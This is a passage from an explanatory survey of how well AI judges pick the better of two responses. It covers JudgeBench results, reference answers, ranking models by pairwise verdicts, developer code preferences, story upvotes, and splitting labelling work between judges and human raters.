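Subramanian ran current models on the original 350 pairs. He tested ordinary language models and 14 *decision models*, which answer a fixed question about a text with only a probability. They are much cheaper to run. The last column of the table shows how some of them did when they could compare each response with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6.

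| Judge | Score | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | – |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | – |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | – |
| pplx-flash 1.2 (decision model) | 70.0% | 91.4% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 66.6% | 88.0% |

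These scores follow a more generous rule than the ones from 2024 and 2025. Subramanian averages a judge's probabilities over the two response orders and then takes the more likely response, so a judge whose choice changes with the order can still get credit, and guessing scores 50%. The difference is large for weak judges. Kev-4B changed its choice on 38.6% of the pairs when the order was reversed, so it would score around 47% under the original rule.

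The best judges have still improved. Even if every pair o3-mini lost in 2025 had been a changed choice worth half a point, it would have scored 90.4%, below both top scores in the table. Subramanian also cites 93.1% for GPT-6 from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026).

JudgeBench still separates weak judges from strong ones, but it can no longer rank the best. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 differ by five or six pairs out of 350, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Faulty labels also matter at this level, because Opus 5.5 missed only about 19 pairs and ten wrong labels would account for over half of them. By 2024, most RewardBench pairs were easy, and the same is now nearly true of JudgeBench for reasoning models.

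Reasoning accounts for much of the spread. It raised GPT-5.6's score from 84.4% to 93.1%. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, went from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could think for up to 4,000 tokens, about as good as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. However, it then took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, while Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, took 0.7 seconds. Subramanian concludes that small judges fall short on correctness mainly because they don't reason, and less because they are small.

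Haiku 5.5, a current model from a leading company, picked the wrong response in about three pairs out of ten, so "2026 judge" is too broad to treat as one category. A developer who needs millions of labels may well choose a model in its price range.

Judges also differ in how often they are confident in their mistakes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 was at least 90% confident in a quarter of its mistakes on JudgeBench, compared with 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The DeepMind method of sending doubtful cases to people would work poorly with a judge like Gemini 3.1 Pro, because with a 90% confidence threshold, people would never see about two thirds of its mistakes.

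When AI judges prefer different responses, they often seem to disagree about which one is correct. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to compare pairs of responses as a whole and on 87 separate qualities. Leaving out two judges with a strong position bias, judges that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons on average. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct, compared with 91.5% on which response was more harmful. Many of the paper's pairs, however, have no single right answer.

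### Giving the judge an answer

If judging is hard because the problem is hard to solve, another model can supply the answer. In Subramanian's version, GPT-5.6 solves each problem once, with reasoning, and writes a short reference answer. The decision model then only has to check whether a response's final answer matches it. With this method, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. Kev-4B gained 21 points, although its own reasoning had not improved.

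The scores cluster just above 90% because they now depend mostly on GPT-5.6's reference answers. Suppose the reference is right on 90% of the problems, makes the same mistake as the wrong response on 5%, and matches neither response on the other 5%. A judge that compares answers perfectly would score 92.5%, getting the first 90% right and guessing correctly on half of the last 5%. A better judge can't do much about the 5% where the reference makes the same mistake as the wrong response.

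Using Jev with a shared reference is useful when there are many responses to the same prompt. In a test with sixteen responses per prompt, one reference and sixteen calls to Jev cost about half a cent and were about as accurate as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, which cost about eight cents.

The reference works less well when the final answer doesn't settle which response is best. RewardBench 2 asks judges to pick the best of four responses, and not all of its questions have one right answer. The reference lowered the scores of two strong judges, d1-ultra (from 86.7% to 79.1%) and Jev (from 81.7% to 75.4%), but raised the score of a weaker one, Kev-4B, from 57.3% to 68.5%.

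### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this by giving them deliberately false references. They took questions from four factual datasets and replaced each known answer with another of the same type. If the answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

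The judge then graded two candidate answers, one that matched the true answer and one that matched the false reference. Its instructions were to grade by the reference alone, so it should have accepted only the second. With the true references, nearly all the judges were right more than 90% of the time. The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen false references.

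| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o may have scored 49.8% by rejecting almost every candidate rather than by guessing. It would have rejected the true answer because it didn't match the false reference, and the matching answer because it wasn't true. Lee and colleagues found that judges failed mainly by rejecting the candidate that matched the false reference. A judge that followed the reference perfectly would score 100%, while one that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the false one.

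Several further results suggest that the judge's own beliefs cause the drop. When the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, the drop nearly vanished. It was larger when the false reference was a famous person than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less sure about. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference.

A blunter prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, although the same request helped when the false reference was plausible. Reasoning seems to have given GPT-4o more chances to reject an absurd reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, so the problem had mostly disappeared for the best judges.

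In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the judge's belief was true and the reference was false. On a hard preference pair, the danger is that a judge with a false belief will reject a true reference. The same tendency to favor its own belief over the reference could cause both errors. The tendency may be weaker on JudgeBench, because its questions are ones GPT-4o was unsure about, and Lee and colleagues found the least resistance where beliefs were weak. Their judges also graded answers one at a time, whereas a judge comparing two responses could pick the one closer to the reference even if both conflict with its belief.

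A judge that does follow the reference marks down correct answers that are missing from it. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, looked at 26 answers that a benchmark had marked wrong because they didn't match its reference answers, but that human annotators found factually correct. On a scale where 1 means correct, judges that saw only the reference answers gave these 26 an average of about 0.3. Judges that also saw facts retrieved from the web gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

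The researchers then built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults retrieved facts. They tested it on 998 new answers, using human labels for 400 of them. Among the judges that saw only references, the one with the lowest overall error gave wrong answers an average score of 0.03 but took an average of 0.20 off correct ones. The new grader took only 0.08 off correct answers but gave wrong ones 0.07. The new grader and the judges it was compared with all ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning, so a capable model doesn't make up for an incomplete list of references. This problem is smaller for a sum, which has one right answer, than for a question such as who discovered something, which may have several.

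### No crowdworkers judged these pairs

Tan and colleagues write that JudgeBench's problems are far too difficult for crowdworkers to judge reliably under time limits, and that people may choose a response because it is longer or sounds more plausible. They had no people judge the pairs, so their study doesn't test these claims or provide a human score to compare with GPT-4o's 56.57% or o3-mini's 80.86%.

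The claim is plausible, given how many errors Wen and colleagues' raters missed in programs after ten minutes of testing. But the researchers chose problems that were hard for GPT-4o, which may not be hard for people. A dentist would probably know which muscle moves the jaw to the right, and a crowdworker with a search engine might find out in a few minutes. A careful person might also do better than the models of 2024 on a logic puzzle that takes patience but no special knowledge.

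Length is also unlikely to make people fail here. Correct and wrong responses are equally long on average, so a rater who always chose the longer one would probably score near 50%. Wrong responses could still mislead people by sounding plausible, since both responses are fluent, confident and fully argued.

A direct test would need few new materials, because the pairs and labels are public. Researchers could give the 11 knowledge pairs in each of the 14 disciplines to specialists in that discipline and to crowdworkers, with the same time limit and access to a search engine for both groups. Human raters should judge each pair only once, because they will remember a pair they have already seen. Their scores can then be compared fairly with an AI judge's average over the two response orders.

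## Preferences that correctness does not settle

In every JudgeBench pair, one response is correct and the other is wrong. Many of the pairs that developers collect don't differ in this way. Two condolence letters may both be free of errors, and two answers to a hard question may both be wrong, but a rater or judge still has to choose. If accuracy on checkable pairs reflects good judgment in general, the judges that do well on JudgeBench should also choose well between responses like these.

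### Ranking models without an answer key

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether an AI judge can rank models by accuracy without the known answers. They took five benchmarks and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, so the models had to answer in their own words. The judge then saw two models' answers to the same question and picked the one it thought more likely to be correct. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to these verdicts, giving one score to each model instead of one to each response, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

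They measured the match with *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every possible pair of models. If both rankings put the same model ahead, the pair is concordant (*C*), and if they don't, it is discordant (*D*):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and a tau of 0 means that the rankings agree on half of the pairs. The researchers ranked 10 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two rankings disagreed on four of the 45 pairs of models, so tau is (41 − 4)/45, or 0.82.

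The table shows the results with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge. The number of discordant pairs can be calculated from the published values of tau.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (college-level exams) | 12 | 4 of 66 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 4 of 45 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 27 | 26 of 351 | 0.85 |
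| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13 | 6 of 78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 12 of 55 | 0.56 |

Kendall's tau averages 0.79 across the benchmarks. Remeli and Hardt give "Kendall's Tau >0.79" for all benchmarks in their conference slides, which is true of the average but not of SimpleQA. They also made the ranking somewhat easier by dropping models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. When they put such models back on GSM8K, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

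The most surprising result is on SimpleQA. gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions, but it put almost four fifths of the model pairs in the right order by comparing answers. When it marked answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, tau was only 0.24. OpenAI's o3, which could answer 59.3% of the questions, did better marking single answers (tau of 0.96) than comparing them (0.82). Comparison doesn't make every weak judge reliable, though. With Microsoft's phi-4 as the judge, the SimpleQA ranking had a tau of just 0.16.

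### Good rankings from poor verdicts

A ranking can be right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and another 60%, and their successes are independent. Only the better model is right on 28% of questions, and only the weaker one on 18%. On the other 54%, both are right or both are wrong. If a judge picks the correct answer in 75% of the pairs that have one, and guesses on the rest, the better model wins

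0.28 × 75% + 0.18 × 25% + 0.54 × 50% = 52.5%

of the comparisons. Over 1,000 questions, that is enough to put the better model ahead about 94% of the time. But a developer who trained on the same verdicts would have a wrong label on a quarter of the pairs where correctness differed.

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. In these pairs, the judges still tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer. A ranking built from them alone had a tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs.

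More accurate models won partly because they showed less of what the researchers call *echo*, in which a model gives its final answer and then fails to stop. It may repeat its last sentence over and over, or invent a new question and answer that too. The judge marked models down for this. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers with echo ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

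To test whether echo caused the preference, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added it to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three times. The judge, o3, originally preferred answer A in 65% of pairs. That fell to 29% when A had the echo and rose to 81% when B had it. When exactly one answer was correct, echo made no clear difference, although the researchers had only 108 such pairs. A weaker judge that can't tell which answer is correct may still be influenced by echo in such pairs.

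Marking down a rambling response is reasonable, but it means that part of the ranking reflects tidiness, which happened to correlate with accuracy among these models. In the example above, suppose the more accurate model is also tidier and wins 60% of the pairs where correctness is equal. Its overall share of wins rises from 52.5% to about 58%. If it is less tidy and wins only 40% of those pairs, its share falls to about 47% and it ranks below the less accurate model.

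Echo will also provide little information about two strong models that both stop when they should. Remeli and Hardt found that the rankings barely changed when they corrected for answer length, formatting and a judge's preference for models from its own family. But they didn't test models trained to win such comparisons, and they call it an open question whether the rankings reflect correctness on open-ended requests.

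### Developers choosing between pieces of code

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used real choices by programmers. They built a tool called TRACE, which measures how well AI judges predict those choices and looks for reasons when they don't. The pairs come from three settings, with about 500 pairs from each:

- In code completion, an add-on for a code editor offered two ways to continue a file, and the developer inserted one.
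- In code editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two edited versions.
- In chat, a visitor to Chatbot Arena asked for help with code and picked one of two replies.

A verdict counts as right if it matches the choice of the one person who made the request. That person knew what the code was for and may have had reasons that don't appear in the file. For a human comparison, the researchers had three engineers judge 30 pairs from each setting without this knowledge and compared their majority vote with the original choice.

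| Setting | Best of the AI judges | Majority of three engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 60.8% | 83.3% | 22.5 points |
| Code editing | 50.8% | 66.7% | 15.9 points |
| Chat | 57.6% | 70.0% | 12.4 points |

The paper gives the gap as 12–23%, but the small sample makes this uncertain. The engineers matched the developer on 25, 20 and 21 of the 30 pairs, so their match rates have margins of error of 13 to 17 points. Only the gap in code completion is clearly too large to be due to chance. The engineers also had the benefit of a majority vote.

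The scoring is also stricter for the judges, most of which had to make the same choice in both response orders to get credit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.6% on code completion under this rule, but it was right on 68.1% of the pairs where its choice didn't change. If each changed choice earned half a point, it would score about 65%. The same adjustment raises GPT-5 mini's chat score from 57.6% to about 64%, which cuts the gap there to roughly 6 points. In another version of the paper, which leaves out the changed choices, the best judges score 6 to 18 points above random guessing.

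Even a perfect judge would not score 100% against individual choices. Suppose in every pair, 70% of developers would prefer response A and 30% would prefer B. A judge that always picks A would match a randomly chosen developer 70% of the time, and no judge could do better without knowing more about that developer. Another developer would match that choice only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the majority vote of three others would match it about 61% of the time. The judge would predict a developer's choice better than other developers do, but 30% of its verdicts would still count as mistakes.

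### From JudgeBench to developers' choices

Mittal and colleagues also compared their results with published scores on checkable pairs, the most direct test of whether one set of results predicts the other. The table lists four judges with scores on JudgeBench's coding pairs. Nemotron is a judge from Nvidia, and GRM-Gemma-2B is a small reward model.

| Judge | JudgeBench coding | Code completion | Code editing | Chat |
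|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 90.5% | 56.2% | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 38.6% | 34.6% | 49.0% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 54.8% | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| Skywork Critic | 47.6% | 48.6% | 32.0% | 51.6% |

Nemotron picked the correct program in 38 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs but matched developers' preferences only 51–57% of the time. The four judges ranked somewhat similarly on the two measures. Of the six possible pairs of judges, the judge with the higher JudgeBench score also matched developers more often in three pairs for code completion, five for editing and four for chat.

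Four judges are too few to say much about the order. The scoring also favors GRM-Gemma-2B, because a reward model can't lose points by changing its choice. Mittal and colleagues conclude that established benchmarks align only weakly with developers' preferences.

### What judges and developers weigh differently

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, the researchers listed criteria for each setting, such as clarity, error handling and amount of explanation. GPT-5.1 marked which response in each pair better met each criterion. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave each criterion.

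In chat, judges preferred more explanation than developers did. In code completion, judges put more weight than developers on whether the logic was sound and less on whether the code was explicit and clear. One developer was writing a function that calculates, for each day, how many days in a row a stock had been at or below that day's price. One completion handled every day in a single loop. The other set the first day's value on a separate line and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the second, more explicit version, while five of the eight judges that made a consistent choice preferred the single loop. If both versions work, unit tests could not show that either choice was wrong.

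These explanations depend on GPT-5.1's reading of each criterion, which may differ from a developer's. Adding the criteria to the judges' prompts did not reliably improve their scores.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) did improve a judge with a more elaborate method in *CriterAlign*. They used a fifth of an existing set of human preferences about code to find where the judge's reasons differed from the likely reasons behind people's votes. They turned these differences into written guidance and had the judge compare the two responses on one criterion at a time before reaching a verdict. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 60.4% to 66.3%. The underlying model was unchanged, so some of the original mistakes came from how the judge compared the responses and what it took into account.

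AI judges can do much better once people have settled what to look for. *Trace2Eval* (2026) tested a judge that assessed the output of coding agents using a rubric based on reasons people had given for their preferences. Its verdicts on whether the output was usable matched the final human labels 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for human raters. These figures don't show how well the judge would choose between two usable programs, where the rubric leaves more room for taste.

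How well a judge agrees with people also depends on the task. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports that, on writing and repairing code, a judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. On code summaries, the judge fell well short of that level. This may be because people can largely agree on whether a program does its job, while the quality of a summary depends on what the reader needs to know.

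### Readers' votes on short stories

Judging stories is even less like running unit tests. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short fiction from prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. Both stories in each pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better.

Upvotes also depend on luck and timing, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and they dropped pairs with close totals. The winner also had to be the story posted later, so it couldn't have won just by being online longer. After these steps, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. The researchers removed more pairs until length gave no advantage, which left 2,480 for testing and 43,827 older ones for training.

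Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest off-the-shelf judge and matched the votes 73% of the time. It dates from early 2025, and newer models might do better. Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the older pairs, and both reached 78% despite being built on much smaller models. The 5-point lead is about 124 of the 2,480 pairs.

These scores can't be compared directly with those for code. An upvote total pools many readers, and the filtering removed pairs with close totals, so the labels are less noisy than one developer's choice. But Fein and colleagues don't report how often a single reader would pick the story with more upvotes, so the 73% could be better or worse than an ordinary reader's score.

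The trained models may have learned one forum's tastes more than how to recognize good writing. The researchers tested their best reward model on five other writing benchmarks, which mostly use edited or model-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, about the same as guessing, and 67% on the fifth.

Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each 64. Crowdworkers preferred the story picked as best 56.4% of the time. The researchers see this as support for their model, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. With only 40 prompts, the true figure could be close to 50%.

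Reasoning greatly improved scores on JudgeBench but made little difference in judging stories. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched the votes 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, scored 70.0%, compared with 70.2% for GPT-4.1, which also doesn't reason at length. Training one of the reward models to write an explanation before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. The researchers suggest that the explanations added noise. The reward model may also have picked up GPT-4.1's habits as a judge, since GPT-4.1 wrote its training examples and matched the votes only 70% of the time.

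### Reasons the results may not carry over

Benchmarks such as JudgeBench contain only pairs in which correctness differs. A judge can score well on them by finding the wrong response and choosing the other one. That method doesn't work when both responses are right, and Remeli and Hardt's study suggests that judges then rely on other features of the text. These benchmarks can't show which features those are or whether people would care about them.

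Correctness is also the only criterion in those pairs. When several criteria matter, a judge may assess each accurately and still choose differently from a person because it weighs them differently. In the chat pairs from TRACE, a judge could correctly identify the fuller explanation of the code and still be marked wrong because the developer preferred the shorter reply, and better reasoning about the code would not fix that.

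When a judge prefers the single loop to the explicit version, it has only failed to predict one developer's choice, and another developer might have agreed with it. Accepting a program with a bug is a mistake whatever anyone thinks of the program. Researchers count both as errors, so 65% on one kind of pair and 85% on the other don't measure the same ability.

### Reasons they may

Open-ended responses contain many claims that someone could check. Suppose a user wants a condolence letter for a colleague, Maria, whose father has died, and one draft is warm and well written but offers sympathy for the loss of her mother. A judge that reads the request carefully should notice the error, and marking the draft down for it has little to do with taste.

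Such cases may be common. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about 20% of ordinary responses, which included product descriptions and how-to answers. If errors occur independently at that rate, exactly one response has an error in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Correctness could then help decide almost a third of the pairs that a developer might call open-ended.

But a judge that is good at catching errors won't necessarily match people's choices more often. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors, and the errors they did report had little effect on their overall ratings. If a rater prefers a fluent response with a wrong date and the judge prefers the accurate one, the disagreement lowers the judge's score. A judge that agrees with people less often may therefore still be good at assessing the checkable part of a response.

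Careful reading should also help with both kinds of pair, because a judge has to keep track of what the user asked for whether it is reading a proof or a story. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and found some losing stories hard to finish because the narrative was confusing or had too many characters. AI judges were also right more often when their explanations discussed the plot. But winning stories often had a clever twist or a good joke, and a judge that understands a joke may still not find it funny.

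On balance, a high score on checkable pairs is good evidence that a judge can handle the checkable parts of other pairs, but Nemotron's results show that it may be little evidence of how well the judge handles the rest.

### Dividing the work between judges and raters

An invented example shows what this means for a developer who needs labels. An AI judge is right on 85% of checkable pairs and 65% of the others. A human rater is right on 75% of both. If 20% of the pairs are checkable, the judge's overall accuracy is

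0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 65% = 69%

The rater is right on 75% of pairs, so the judge is worse overall despite its 10-point lead on checkable pairs. If a share *p* of the pairs is checkable, the judge is right on (65 + 20*p*)% of all pairs, so it matches the rater's 75% when half the pairs are checkable.

The developer can use both the judge and the rater. The last column below shows the result if the judge labels the checkable pairs and the rater labels the rest.

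| Share of checkable pairs | Judge alone | Rater alone | Work divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 81% | 75% | 83% |

Dividing the work gives the best result in every row. It helps most at 50%, where the judge and the rater have the same overall score. At 20%, it adds only 2 points over the rater alone, but it saves a fifth of the rater's time.

Someone first has to sort the pairs, and sorting mistakes reduce accuracy. If 20% of the pairs are checkable and the sorting is right 90% of the time for both kinds, total accuracy is 76%, compared with 77% for perfect sorting. If the sorting is right only 80% of the time, the gain disappears. The judge then receives equal numbers of checkable and uncheckable pairs, each 16% of the total, and the 10 points it gains on the checkable pairs cancel the 10 it loses on the others.

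Sorting by the kind of pair differs from DeepMind's method, which sends people the cases where the model was unsure. A judge may be very confident that a fuller explanation is better and still disagree with most users. For such pairs, its confidence is useful only if the developer has checked that the judge matches people's choices more often when it is more confident.

To estimate the percentages used in the example, a developer could score the judge and the raters on a sample of each kind of pair, using trusted answers for the checkable pairs and the choices of other people, ideally users, for the rest. The sample has to be large enough to show a difference of 10 points. A score of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 30 pairs, as in the TRACE comparison, and under 5 points with 400 pairs.

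Two judges that both score 65% could affect training very differently, depending on the kind of mistakes they make. Scattered mistakes mostly weaken the training signal. But if most of a judge's mistakes on uncheckable pairs favor longer explanations, the reward model will learn to favor them too, even when users prefer short ones. A developer would have to read the pairs each judge got wrong to tell the two apart.
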